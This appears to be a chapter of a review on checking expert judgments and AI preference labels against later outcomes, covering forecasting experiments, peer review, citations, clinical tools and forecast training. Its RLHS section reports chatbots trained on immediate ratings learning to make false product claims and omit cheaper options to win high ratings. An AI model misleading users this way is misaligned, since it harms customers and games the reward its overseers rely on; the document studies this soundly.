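A researcher can avoid missing outcomes by testing every option. If economists forecast which of fifteen incentives will make people work hardest, and the researcher tests all fifteen on separate groups, the researcher has an outcome for each one, whichever the economists picked. These studies come closest in form to preference labels, since experts rate or rank a set of options. Later events then show which option did better.

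### Forecasting experiments

DellaVigna and Pope (2018), in *Predicting Experimental Results*, asked academics to forecast the results of an experiment on what motivates effort. The experiment, described in *What Motivates Effort?*, had 9,861 participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Participants alternated between pressing the "a" and "b" keys for ten minutes, scoring a point for each pair. The researchers divided them into 18 groups of about 550, whose instructions differed in only one paragraph. For example, one group earned an extra 10 cents for every 100 points, while other groups had non-monetary motives, such as a comparison with their peers.

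The academics saw the results of three groups that had received different rates of pay, which showed them how strongly people responded to money. They then forecast the average score of each of the other 15 groups. DellaVigna and Pope could not leak the full results because they did not look at them until the academics had finished. They approached 314 economists and psychologists, and 208 gave a full set of forecasts.

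The average of these 208 forecasts had a correlation of 0.77 with the results. Its average error was smaller than that of 96% of the individual academics, and averaging only five forecasts brought a large improvement. On several treatments, most academics beat the average, but those who beat it on one treatment generally did worse on others.

Academics with more expertise did not forecast better. Full professors were, if anything, less accurate than assistant professors. Citation counts, field, earlier work on the topic and experience with Mechanical Turk made no difference either. This surprised the academics, who had expected highly cited colleagues to do better.

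The researchers also collected forecasts from PhD students, undergraduates, MBA students and 762 Mechanical Turk workers. The undergraduates, MBA students and workers had larger errors than the academics but ranked the treatments just as well. In each of these groups, individual rankings had an average correlation of about 0.4 with the true ranking. The workers misjudged how much effort people make in general, which does not affect a ranking. The correlation was 0.95 for the workers' average forecast and 0.83 for the academics', though with only 15 treatments, a few swapped positions could account for the gap.

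A forecaster's accuracy on some treatments predicted accuracy on others, especially among non-experts. DellaVigna and Pope used this, along with measures of effort and confidence, to pick out the best fifth of the undergraduates and PhD students. On forecasts not used in the selection, those students were 15% more accurate than the academics. The Good Judgment Project had similarly identified its superforecasters by their scores.

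Forecasters did much worse in a field experiment on exercise. In *A guide to megastudies*, Duckworth and Milkman (2022) define a megastudy as a huge field experiment that tests many treatments at once in one sample against one objective measure. In *Megastudies improve the impact of applied behavioural science* (Milkman, Gromet and colleagues, 2021), the measure was weekly gym visits. According to *Megastudies*, a later review of the method, 30 scientists from 15 American universities designed 54 four-week programs and tested them on 61,293 people.

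Milkman and colleagues had impartial judges forecast the results of programs meant to increase gym visits, but the judges failed to predict which programs would be most effective. About 45% of the programs significantly increased visits, by 9% to 27%. The best one gave people a tiny reward for coming back after a missed workout.

Differences between the two experiments probably explain much of this. The key-pressing treatments ranged from bonus payments to mere encouragement, and the academics had three results to start from. The gym programs all encouraged the same people to do the same thing, and the successful ones had fairly similar effects. With about 1,100 people in each program, part of the final order was also due to chance, which no judge can forecast. The academics' 0.77 is therefore weak evidence of how well they would choose among a few similar proposals, which is what a government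 or firm usually asks of its advisers.

### Research ideas scored on benchmarks

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) compares experts with language models on a similar task in AI research, where an idea's outcome is its score on a benchmark, a standard set of test problems. The test has 1,585 pairs of ideas from conference papers, such as two ways of getting round a model's safety training, and the judge had to say which idea in each pair performed better. All the pairs were published after the underlying model's training data ended, so the model could not have memorized the results.

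When 25 human experts judged which of two ideas about language processing would do better, they were right 48.9% of the time, no better than chance. A system that combined GPT-4.1 with a tool for finding related papers was right 64.4% of the time. The model had been fine-tuned, or trained further on this task, using 6,000 other pairs. On unpublished ideas, including some that an AI had proposed, the system was right 63.6% of the time.

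Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, collected 11,488 pairs of ideas from public leaderboards and told the judge which benchmark would decide the matter. A small model they fine-tuned chose correctly in 77.1% of the test pairs, and GPT-5, without extra training, in 61.1%. The two studies' percentages are not comparable, because Mule's team only paired ideas whose scores differed by at least about 0.8 standard deviations, which left out the closest and hardest choices. Their main test also contains ideas from the same years as the training data, some of which a model could have seen before.

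These studies test judgments against something closer to a true outcome than most research on scientific judgment does, because nobody's opinion decides which idea scores higher on a benchmark. But a benchmark score measures only how well a method does on that benchmark, and some good ideas have other aims.

### Management pitches sorted by journal tier

Most research ideas have no benchmark, so Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, used the standing of the journal that published the work instead. They took 120 recent management articles from 19 journals and reduced each to a short pitch with only its research question and theoretical framing. The judges sorted the pitches into four tiers (exceptional, strong, fair and limited), and each tier contained 30.

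The experts were 48 current editors and editorial board members, who each rated eight pitches. A second panel had 174 doctoral and postdoctoral researchers. The team also tested 11 leading language models available in March 2026, and fine-tuned several models on 4,479 other pitches labeled with the tier of the journal that had published them. The table gives the share of pitches that each judge put in exactly the right tier.

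| Judge | Correct |
|---|---|
| Random guess | 25% |
| 11 leading language models, average | 31.1% |
| Junior researchers, individually | 31.7% |
| Editors and board members, individually | 36.2% |
| Best of the 11 models (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 38.8% |
| Junior researchers, majority vote | 40.8% |
| Editors and board members, majority vote | 41.6% |
| Best fine-tuned model (Qwen3-4B, a small model) | 59.2% |

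The majority votes exclude pitches with tied votes, which leaves 103 for the junior researchers and 89 for the editors. This probably overstates both panels' accuracy, since people tend to split on the harder pitches. Career stage, confidence and familiarity with the topic did not predict which editors were accurate.

The models did poorly partly because of the question's format. Six of the 11 never put a pitch in the lowest tier, and Claude Opus 4.6 put 87% of the pitches in a single tier. When asked to pick the better of two pitches, GPT-5.2 was right 78.7% of the time, Gemini 3.1 Pro 77.3%, and a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 84.3%. The gap between ordinary and fine-tuned models is much smaller on this task because a judge who rates everything too generously can still rank two pitches correctly. Editors have the same difficulty to a lesser degree. They agreed on the exact tier barely more often than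 chance would produce (kappa of 0.047) but agreed moderately on the order (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.307).

The study's greater weakness is that journal tiers are themselves based on expert judgment. Reviewers and editors decided which journal would publish each article, and management scholars on the research team assigned each journal to a tier. No one checked whether the ideas proved true or useful. The fine-tuned model learned to predict which tier of journal would publish an idea, just as a reward model learns to predict which answer raters will choose. If the journals undervalue a line of research, the model will undervalue it too, and doing so will raise its measured accuracy.

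Gong and colleagues acknowledge that a tier is only a proxy for true quality. They claim that thousands of noisy editorial decisions add up to a signal that no single editor has. This is plausible, and Goldberg's formulas similarly beat the clinicians they copied. But Goldberg could check his formulas against the patients' diagnoses. Without a comparable outcome, nobody can tell whether the model has learned good judgment or the field's habits. An editor whose rating differs from the tier may have seen merit that the journals missed.

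The team also tested shortened pitches, with much of the wording around the idea removed. The accuracy of one small model fell from 57.5% to 33.3%, which suggests that it had relied on phrasing, while a larger model's fell only from 55.0% to 49.2%. In another test, a model trained on articles from 2015 to 2020 scored 46.7%, compared with 58.3% for the same model trained on recent ones, and it rated too many pitches exceptional. The top journals had become harder to get into, so the "correct" tier for an idea had changed.

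*How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (Lu, Luo and Yu, 2026) also uses publication decisions as the outcome, in this case for finance papers. GPT-4o refereed papers from the field's main 2024 meetings, and the researchers checked two years later which had appeared in the top three finance journals. Papers that the model scored one standard deviation higher were 44% more likely to be published there. Its ratings of correctness and clarity predicted publication, but its ratings of originality and significance did not. Only about 18 papers (6.5%) reached those journals, so the study could easily have missed a weak relationship. The result recurred with GPT-5 and with a small set of accounting papers. It fits the management study, where untrained models also had trouble judging what journals would consider important.

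### Citations as the outcome

Citations come from a whole research community rather than a handful of reviewers, and citation counts exist for nearly every paper. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) turned them into labels with the same form as preference labels. Older papers have had longer to collect citations and some fields cite much more than others, so the researchers compared only papers from the same field and year. They started from 2.1 million papers on the preprint server arXiv and kept pairs in which one paper had significantly more citations. This produced 720,341 pairs, each with two titles and abstracts and a record of which paper was cited more.

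They then trained language models to choose between the two papers. The model wrote out its reasoning and named a winner, and they rewarded it when its choice matched the citations. They counted an answer as right only if the model also chose correctly with the two papers in the opposite order. Under this rule, random guessing scores 25%, and always picking the first paper scores 0.

The best trained judge was right on 82.7% of 1,000 test pairs, up from 69.7% before training. GPT-5.4 reached 81.6% without special training, and the difference between the two could easily be chance. The trained judge was also right on 83.1% of 904 pairs of papers from 2025, after the period its training covered, so its skill carries over to newer papers and doesn't come only from remembering famous old ones.

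This shows that a title and abstract contain much information about which paper will attract more attention. But the judge may not be right four times out of five for any two papers, since the pairs leave out papers with similar citation counts. Matching by field and year also doesn't control for other causes of citations, such as the authors' fame and a topic's popularity within its field. In an example that Tong and colleagues print, the judge compares two papers published a week apart and prefers the one on a more general subject, partly because its relevance should last longer. That is a sensible way to predict citations, but it doesn't check whether either paper is correct.

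Gong and colleagues object that citations accumulate over years and depend on the journal's prestige and the authors' connections. Their own outcome, journal tier, also affects citations, so the two proxies partly overlap.

The researchers also used the judge as a reward model to train a second model to propose new research ideas. An idea that has not been written up has no citations to count, so the judge's prediction stands in for the outcome, and the training can reward ideas that merely look like frequently cited papers.

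### Reviewers' scores against later citations

Machine learning conferences publish reviewers' scores, often including those for rejected papers, so researchers can test whether the scores predict citations. In *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, Huang and Zhou (2026) counted citations over 17 months for papers submitted to the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). In *ReviewGuard*, Rasool, Huang and colleagues (2026) pooled papers submitted to several conferences between 2018 and 2025. The table gives rank correlations between the average reviewer score and citations, including earlier results for ICLR 2020 that Huang and Zhou cite.

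| Papers | Number | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2025, all decisions | 126 | 0.57 |
| ICLR 2025, accepted | 74 | 0.43 |
| ICLR 2025, rejected | 34 | 0.41 |
| ICLR 2020, accepted as posters | not given | 0.17 |
| ICLR 2020, rejected or withdrawn | not given | 0.22 |
| 2018–2025, the 1,000 most-cited accepted papers | 1,000 | 0.18 |
| 2018–2025, the 1,000 most-cited papers first rejected, then published elsewhere | 1,000 | 0.49 |

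The 0.57 correlation for all decisions is partly caused by the reviewers' own decisions. Accepted papers are more visible, so a high score can lead to citations as well as predict them. This is similar to the incorporation bias that affects some studies of diagnosis. Comparing accepted papers only with one another removes most of this effect, but it is still unclear whether the correlation among accepted papers is 0.43 or 0.18.

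Much of the difference comes from how the researchers chose the papers. Huang and Zhou wanted an even spread of scores, so they took 30 papers at each score from 2 to 8 and every paper at the extremes. Only 15 of the conference's 11,513 scored submissions averaged about 9 or 10, and all 15 went into the original sample of 232. An ordinary set of accepted papers is bunched just above the threshold, and reviewers have less to distinguish. If a correlation is r and the spread of scores shrinks to a fraction u of its former width, the correlation becomes

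$$r' = \frac{r\,u}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + r^2u^2}}$$

provided that the relationship is otherwise the same. Halving the spread lowers 0.43 to 0.23. Rasool's team also kept only the most-cited fifth or so of its accepted papers. Papers that reviewers liked and readers ignored are missing, as are those that deserved their low scores and few citations, which weakens the correlation further.

Huang and Zhou compared papers from a single conference over the same 17 months, while a pooled set mixes papers scored in different years and at different conferences, where a 7 may not mean the same thing. The smaller study's correlation of 0.43 comes from 74 papers, so the true value could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.6, and the study excludes papers with no citations. The ICLR 2020 figures support the lower correlation for ordinary accepted papers. Reviewers seem able to tell very good submissions from very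 bad ones, but only weakly able to predict which of the papers they accept will be cited most.

The 0.49 correlation for rejected papers is hard to believe, because it doesn't fit the averages that Rasool and colleagues report. When they sorted these papers into tenths by citations, the top tenth averaged 214 citations and the bottom tenth averaged 6. Reviewers' scores averaged 5.32 for the top tenth and 5.06 for the bottom tenth, with no steady decline between them. If scores for individual papers had a standard deviation of even half a point, averages this flat would imply a correlation below 0.1. The averages for accepted papers are about as flat, so their correlation of 0.18 may also be too high.

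The same paper contains a figure of 0.427 for accepted papers, but this doesn't support Huang and Zhou's 0.43 because it is the score of a language model that Rasool and colleagues trained to predict citations. They trained it on their accepted papers and seem to have drawn the 1,000 test papers from the same set, so some of its score may come from memorization. They also report that the model would have rescued 10.2% of the highly cited rejected papers and the human reviewers only 1.8%. The reviewers could hardly have done well on that test, since it included only papers they had rejected.

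### How much averaging adds

Averaging helped in every study here that tried it, but by very different amounts. Suppose that each expert's judgments have a correlation of r with the outcome and ρ with another expert's judgments. The average of n experts then has a correlation with the outcome of

$$r_n = \frac{r\sqrt{n}}{\sqrt{1 + (n-1)\rho}}$$

As n grows, this approaches r/√ρ. In the effort experiment, one person's ranking scored about 0.4 and a large group's about 0.8, which implies ρ was about 0.25. The formula gives 0.63 for five people and 0.75 for twenty, so five people provide more than half of the possible gain over one person.

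Peer review has less to gain from larger panels. Huang and Zhou estimate that a single reviewer's score at ICLR 2025 has a reliability (ρ) of 0.327, and that the average of the usual four reviewers has a reliability of 0.663. Going from one reviewer to four raises the correlation with any later outcome by about 40%. Going from four to an unlimited number would raise it by at most another 23%, from 0.18 to 0.22. Reviewers therefore predict citations poorly mainly because of what they have in common, either a shared mistake or a lack of information in the paper, rather than because they disagree.

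The results for the management pitches are similar. Majority voting added about 5 percentage points for the editors, with about three votes per pitch, and 9 for the junior researchers, with about 21. The two groups did equally well when the junior panels were cut to the size of the editors' panels, so most of the gain seems to come from the first few votes. Majority voting is also a poor way to combine tiers. If three editors choose "strong", "fair" and "limited", the vote is tied, although "fair" is the obvious compromise. Averaging the tiers as numbers would have used the editors' agreement about order and given an answer for many of the 31 tied pitches.

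Averaging also assumes that the experts are estimating the same thing. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation* that quantum researchers had opposite preferences between the same two proposals, particularly when one was better on some criteria and worse on others. If one researcher cares most about novelty and another about usefulness, averaging their judgments does not give a more accurate estimate of either quality.

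### Which outcome counts as better

Which option does better can depend on the proxy used to measure success. Reviewers' scores had some correlation with citations in every sample in the table, but Huang and Zhou cite an analysis of 8,586 accepted ICLR papers in which the scores had almost no correlation (−0.003) with a citation-based measure of how far a paper disrupts earlier work. They also compared five ways of having a language model score papers. The methods ranked differently depending on whether they were compared with reviewers' scores, acceptance decisions or citations, and no method came first on all three.

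Lengthening the follow-up sometimes makes little difference. Huang and Zhou's citation counts after 12 and 17 months ranked the papers almost identically (correlation 0.992), though neither period is long enough to show which papers the field will still use in ten years. Time mattered much more in the gym experiment, where 45% of the programs increased visits while they were running, but only 8% had a significant, measurable effect after the four weeks ended. A judge who correctly picked a program that worked during the month would usually have picked one with no detectable lasting effect.

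## Preference labels for language models set against consequences

Developers have collected enormous numbers of preference labels, but researchers have hardly ever compared them with what later happened to the people who used the answers. The closest work is an experiment with simulated consequences, a few studies that went back to real users or patients, and a proposal that has not yet produced results. Other researchers have trained models directly on resolved events instead of preference labels.

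### Why an immediate rating rewards false hope

A rater who scores an answer as soon as she has read it has to guess how things will turn out, and the answer affects her guess. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, argue that training on such ratings therefore favors answers that raise people's expectations. Suppose a customer asks a store's chatbot which of three televisions has 8K resolution, and none of them does. If the chatbot answers truthfully, she buys nothing and is neither better nor worse off. If it claims that one of them does, she may buy it. Say that the right television would leave her better off by 1 and the wrong one worse off by 1. If she is 90% sure that the claim is true, she expects to gain 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and gives the conversation a high rating, although she has lost 1. Training the chatbot on ratings like hers will lead to more false claims.

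Asking for the rating after the outcome removes this problem, because the rating then depends on the television she got. But waiting for real outcomes takes time and lets some people act on bad advice. Liang and colleagues propose having a language model simulate what the customer would probably do and what would follow, and showing this to raters before they rate the advice. The simulation has to use the facts about the product, not the chatbot's description of it, so that a more flattering description doesn't raise the rating. The simulated outcome may still be wrong.

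They also work out how much a rating misses if the rater sees only the first N steps of the consequences. If each step counts γ times as much as the one before, at most a share γ^(N+1) of the total possible value lies beyond those steps. With γ = 0.9, a rater who sees 20 steps could miss 11% of it, and one who sees 50 steps less than 1%. This is reassuring for advice about a television but much less so for pension advice, whose main consequences come last. A γ that shrinks them to almost nothing would misrepresent what the user cares about.

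### A shopping chatbot trained with simulated hindsight

Liang and colleagues tested the idea mainly on a chatbot that advises shoppers. Each case had three products of the same kind, each with a price and eight features. A table that the chatbot but not the customer could see listed each feature as present, absent or unspecified. The customer needed one particular feature and sometimes also wanted the lowest price. The conversation was worth 0 to her if she bought nothing and −1 if her purchase lacked the feature. Otherwise, its value was the lowest price of any product with the feature divided by the price she paid, so the best choice scored 1.

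Meta's large language model Llama 3.1 70B played the customer in training, and no people took part. It talked to the chatbots of two stores, chose what to buy from each, and recorded which store's service it preferred. In one condition it gave this preference right after the conversations. In the other, it was first told whether the product it had bought met its requirement. The researchers used 10,000 labels of each kind to train a much smaller model, Llama 2 7B, either through a reward model or directly on the labels. In the table, both satisfaction and value run from −1 to 1.

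| Training | Feedback | Simulated customers' satisfaction | Value to the customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through a reward model | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Through a reward model | Hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Directly on the labels | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| Directly on the labels | Hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

Since no purchase scores below −1, an average of −0.71 means at least 71% of the simulated customers bought a product without the feature they needed. They still gave the chatbot almost perfect ratings. Hindsight training helped nearly as much when the small model simulated the outcomes itself, which supports the claim that the simulator does not have to be very accurate.

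The customer learned only about the product she had bought, so a chatbot could leave out a cheaper alternative without her finding out. In one case she needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and two machines had them, at $950 and $770. The hindsight-trained chatbot told her only about the $950 one, and she bought it. The purchase still scored 770/950, or 0.81. The chatbot trained on immediate feedback steered her to a machine whose table entry did not say whether the racks were adjustable.

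The labels are only as accurate as the model's simulation of the customer. In a separate check, 30 people judged each of ten cases, and the majority agreed with the model's preference every time. With only ten cases, that result is also compatible with a true agreement rate of about 70%.

### Two hundred people before and after the facts

Liang and colleagues then tested two trained chatbots, this time built on Llama 3 8B, with 200 people recruited online. Each person worked through one of ten shopping cases with one of the chatbots, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product had the required feature. Participants rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep the product or return it.

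| | Chatbot trained on immediate feedback | Chatbot trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the facts | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the facts | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value to the customer | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first row gives the kind of evidence that developers usually collect, and the two chatbots are practically tied on it. A developer choosing between them on those ratings would have had little basis for a choice and might have narrowly picked the worse one. Once people knew what they had bought, the chatbots were more than a point apart. For the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, people's first ratings had no detectable relationship with the value they received. The first ratings were related to value for the other chatbot, probably because its answers were more often true.

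The evidence is weaker than the reported significance levels suggest (the reported chance of a gap this large in the second ratings is 4 in 100 million). The researchers prepared the chatbots' replies in advance, so the ten people in a group read largely the same answers. This makes the study closer to a comparison of ten cases than of 200 independent conversations, although the hindsight-trained chatbot did consistently better across the cases.

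The consequences were also simulated. The participants spent about five minutes on the task, earned $1.10 and bought nothing. The outcome was an entry in a table the researchers had written. The study shows that people lower their ratings when they discover that a chatbot misled them about a fact. It can't show whether raters would recognize the better of two honest answers about changing jobs, where the outcome isn't known for a year.

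### Users who looked again after two days

In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026), eight people installed a browser extension that prompted them to rate certain of their own conversations with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, such as those about shopping, travel or homework. If they later opened an email on the same topic that shared enough words with the conversation, the extension prompted them for a second rating. Over two weeks it recorded 182 conversations, of which 71 received both ratings, on average 44 hours apart.

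Trust ratings changed in 40 of the 71 conversations and fell in 32 of those. Trust was the only one of five qualities with a statistically significant change (p = .045), and that change would not be significant after correcting for the five tests. All 29 changes in clarity ratings were downward, yet the p-value was .068. A p-value that high makes sense only if the test counted people instead of conversations and about four people made all 29 changes. Counting people is the right method, but it leaves very little data.

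In interviews, participants gave some reasons for the changes. One had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy on a chatbot's word, then learned that the policy had been repealed. But another said the repeated surveys had made her more critical of chatbots. The study had no comparison group, so it can't separate this effect from that of experience. The email was also only a prompt and did not prove that anyone had acted on the answer. The study therefore compares an early opinion with a later one, and nobody checked either against an outcome.

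### Advice that people followed

A much larger study comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. In 2025 Luettgau and colleagues reported a randomized trial with 2,302 people in the UK. Some spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, while a control group had a casual conversation with it. Two to three weeks later, about 75% of those who had received advice said they had followed it, but their well-being was no better than the control group's.

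Acting on advice about one's own marriage or job is a much stronger endorsement than clicking on the better of two answers, yet in this trial it brought no measurable lasting benefit. This is a reason not to treat approval as evidence that advice helps. But 20 minutes of advice is a small influence on a person's life, and a general measure of well-being could easily miss the benefit of solving a problem with a landlord or a sore knee. The trial also didn't compare how much good two competing pieces of advice did, which a direct test of a preference label would require.

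### Physicians' ratings and patients' recovery

One study of a clinical assistant has both expert ratings and patient outcomes. In 2025 Korom and colleagues, from OpenAI and Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi, compared clinicians with and without access to a tool called AI Consult across 39,849 visits to 15 clinics. The tool checks the clinician's notes and decisions during the visit and warns of possible mistakes. Independent physicians reviewed the records of a sample of visits and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. At follow-up, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance.

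The two results are compatible. Most people who visit a primary care clinic recover whatever the clinician does, so fewer errors might change very few outcomes. Reliably detecting a fall from 4.3% to 3.8% would take about 25,000 patients in each group, more than the study had. The reviewers' ratings are more sensitive, but they are based on written records, and a tool that prompts clinicians to write fuller notes may improve the records more than the care. Group averages also cannot show whether the reviewers were right about individual visits. To test that, researchers would have to check whether patients recovered less often after visits the reviewers had marked as containing an error.

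### Clinicians' overrides as preference labels

When a clinician rejects a tool's recommendation and does something else, the decision in effect records a preference between two options, and the patient's later health provides some evidence about the choice. *Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) proposes using overrides to train clinical AI in this way. The paper comes from Altitude, a company that works with such a system. In its example, the system recommends a guideline-supported drug for a patient with heart failure, but the clinician refers him to a cardiologist instead. This gives a pair in which the referral is preferred to the drug.

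Such a pair is useful only if one knows why the clinician departed from the recommendation, so the proposal sorts overrides into five types.

| Type | Reason for the override | What the developer would update |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The clinician knows something that isn't in the record, such as that the patient doesn't take his pills | The data about the patient |
| Judgment | She has the same facts and disagrees | The reward model |
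| Workflow | She agrees but lacks the time or staff | Nothing |
| Protocol | A clinic rule requires something else, such as a specialist's approval | The data about the clinic |
| Capability | She lacks the skill or confidence to carry out the recommendation | An estimate of her skill, which may prompt extra support |

Clinicians don't state the type, so a program would have to infer it from their past overrides, what they did instead, and what their colleagues do. The last type matters most to Singh and colleagues. If 35 of 50 clinicians refer patients elsewhere because they have never started anyone on the drug, a reward model trained on their choices will score the drug poorly, and the system will stop recommending it. Singh and colleagues would therefore weight each clinician by β₀ + β₁κ, where κ is the clinician's estimated skill from 0 to 1.

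Whether this works depends on the constants β₀ and β₁, and the proposal gives no values for them. Suppose the 35 each have a skill of 0.2 and the 15 who accept the drug each have 0.9. With β₀ = 0.1 and β₁ = 1, the 35 have a total weight of 10.5 and the 15 have 15, so the drug wins. Raising β₀ to 0.5 changes the totals to 24.5 and 21, and the drug loses.

The estimate of skill is also circular. It measures how well the reward model predicts a clinician's choices, so a clinician who is right when the model is wrong looks unskilled. Singh and colleagues recognize this problem and would reject any finished model whose preferred actions are associated with worse patient outcomes.

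That check may not show whether an override caused the outcome, a problem that Singh and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose clinicians follow the recommendation for 80 mild and 20 severe cases and override it for 20 mild and 80 severe ones. If 10% of mild cases and 50% of severe ones end up in the hospital whatever the clinician does, the rate is 18% after accepted recommendations and 42% after overrides. The overrides would look harmful even though they made no difference. Singh and colleagues say that developers must use statistical methods that adjust for such differences between patients, but they do not apply any. Standard adjustments also work only for recorded differences, and in their first type of override the clinician knew something that was not recorded. Selective labels are a further problem, because once the system stops making a recommendation, there are no more overrides or outcomes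 that could show that removing it was a mistake.

The paper reports no data but says tests of its predictions are under way. Its figure of 10,000 to 15,000 overrides and acceptances per clinician in six months is only illustrative. Existing evidence on overrides gives reason for caution, since most of the judges and managers studied so far made worse decisions when they departed from a rule.

### Training on events that have resolved

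In mathematics and programming, developers can reward a model for answers that a program has checked, without a rater. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to forecasts. The model read a question from the betting site Polymarket and news headlines published before a chosen date, then stated a probability. Its reward was the negative of its Brier score, so reporting its actual estimate maximized its expected reward.

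The standard training method partly undid this. It has the model answer each question several times, compares each answer's reward with the group's average, and divides the difference by the spread of rewards in the group. After the division, a very large miss counts for little more than a slight one. A model trained this way put 39% of its forecasts below 10% or above 90%, many of them at exactly 0% or 100%. Without the division, the share was 8%.

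In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) used the log score as the reward, which punishes confident mistakes more severely than the Brier score does. A forecaster who gives 1% to an event that then happens loses 0.98 under the Brier score and 4.6 under the log score. They trained the model Qwen3-32B on 5,120 questions that a program generated from the news. Another language model read later news to decide what had happened. The table gives Brier scores for both projects on questions from after the training period. Scores in different rows aren't comparable.

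| Test questions | Before training | After training | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,265 from Polymarket (2025 paper) | 0.215 | 0.190 | OpenAI's o1: 0.202; market price: 0.151 |
| 293 from Metaculus (2026 paper) | 0.247 | 0.179 | A model seven times larger: 0.211 |
| 500 generated from the news (2026 paper) | 0.243 | 0.198 | The same larger model: 0.226 |

The improvement is 27% on Metaculus questions and about 19% on the generated ones. These are real gains, but the untrained model had scored hardly better than 0.25, the score for always answering 50%. The 2025 model was still much less accurate than the market price, and the 2026 paper does not compare its model with Metaculus's human forecasters. Most of the researchers on the 2025 paper and all of those on the 2026 paper work for Lightning Rod Labs, which generates training questions of this kind.

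These projects trained models on events that had already happened and hid later information from them, whereas *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained models on events that had not yet happened. Every evening three small models searched the web and answered questions due to resolve the next day, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas would fall within a certain range. The next evening the system collected the results and updated the models. Their accuracy, Brier scores and calibration generally improved over eight days.

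Even with a one-day delay, the system could not retrieve outcomes for about 36% of the questions, which it discarded. Some of these questions were about events that had been postponed or canceled, so the models probably got less practice at predicting delays. The models could also look up prediction markets during their searches, and may have partly learned to copy the odds.

### Why forecasts are easier to score than advice

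A single outcome can score every possible forecast of an event. If it rains, a developer can score forecasts of 20%, 50% and 90%, so she can have the model produce several forecasts and reward the best. Pairs of papers labeled by citations have the same advantage, because both papers collect citations whichever one the judge prefers. But if a user asks how to handle a quarrel with her boss and follows one of two suggestions, the result is evidence about that suggestion and almost none about the other. Hindsight simulation invents an outcome for each answer, so a model trained on those outcomes can learn about good advice only what the simulator can predict.

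A forecasting question also comes with a date and a rule for deciding the answer. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) surveys only systems whose predictions can be scored against an outcome, and it excludes commentary that makes no such prediction. Most advice would be excluded too. "Talk to her before the meeting" has no date on which it comes true, and two users who get the same result may disagree about whether it was a good one.

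Xu and colleagues also list the unsolved problem that a forecast people use can affect the event it predicts. For example, a doctor's prediction that a comatose patient won't wake can lead to the withdrawal of life support. Forecasters can often avoid this problem by choosing questions their forecasts are unlikely to influence, such as tomorrow's temperature in Dallas. Developers of models that give advice can't do the same, because advice is meant to influence what happens.

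## Designing an outcome study for preference labels

The owner of an online coffee shop asks a chatbot how to win back customers who have not ordered for three months. One answer is to email them a 20% discount code, and the other is to email them news of new coffees at full price. A marketing expert marks one answer as better, and a developer trains a reward model on that label. The label is in effect a forecast of which email will win back more customers, so a researcher can score it if she finds shops willing to try both.

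### Choosing the outcome, the pairs and the judges

The researcher first chooses the outcome and the horizon, which is how long she will wait before measuring it. Counting orders would favor the discount, since people buy more when coffee is cheap, so she uses profit from the emailed customers over the next six months. Two weeks would be too short to show whether customers who came for the discount ever buy again. The right horizon depends on the outcome. Singh and colleagues, in their scheme for learning from clinicians' overrides, give the examples of blood pressure after 30 days and hospital stays within 90 days.

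She then samples pairs of answers to real users' requests. She can't tell whether the experts or a simple rule judges better from pairs on which both choose the same answer, so she tests a larger share of the pairs on which they disagree and corrects for this afterwards. Suppose they disagree on 300 of 1,000 candidate pairs. She tests all 300, plus a random 100 of the 700 on which they agree, and counts each of those 100 seven times. If the experts' choice matches the outcome in 55% of the disagreements and 65% of the agreements, their hit rate is 62% for all 1,000 pairs, compared with an uncorrected 57.5% for the 400 tested. The rule was right in the other 45% of the disagreements, so its corrected hit rate is 59%.

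Each judge records a choice, a probability that the chosen answer is better, and the date. The probability can be graded with a Brier score. The date shows that the label came before the result and what the judge could have known at the time.

The person who calculates each shop's profit should not know which answer the experts preferred. Otherwise the experts' opinion could influence the calculation, which is called incorporation bias. The shop owners shouldn't know either, because an owner who hears that experts liked her email may work harder on the campaign. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) relies on a similar condition in a trial of a bail risk score. The defendants did not know whether the judge had seen the score, so it could affect their behavior only through the judge's decision.

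The researcher scores several judges on the same pairs.

| Judge | What its score helps to show |
|---|---|
| Experts | Whether their labels predict results at all |
| Novices | Whether training and experience improve the labels |
| Simple rule: prefer the longer answer | Whether the experts add anything to a rule that costs nothing |
| Language model | Whether a developer could use it in place of the experts |
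| Reward model | Whether the signal used in training tracks results |

The standard formula, 1/(1 + e^(−g)), converts the gap g between the reward model's scores for two answers into the probability that raters prefer the higher-scoring one. A gap of 1.1 means a 75% chance. The study then measures how often the higher-scoring answer brings in more profit.

### When both answers can be tried

A shop with many lapsed customers can send one of two emails to a random half of them and the other to the rest. Developers can also check both computer programs in a pair, or both forecasts of the same event.

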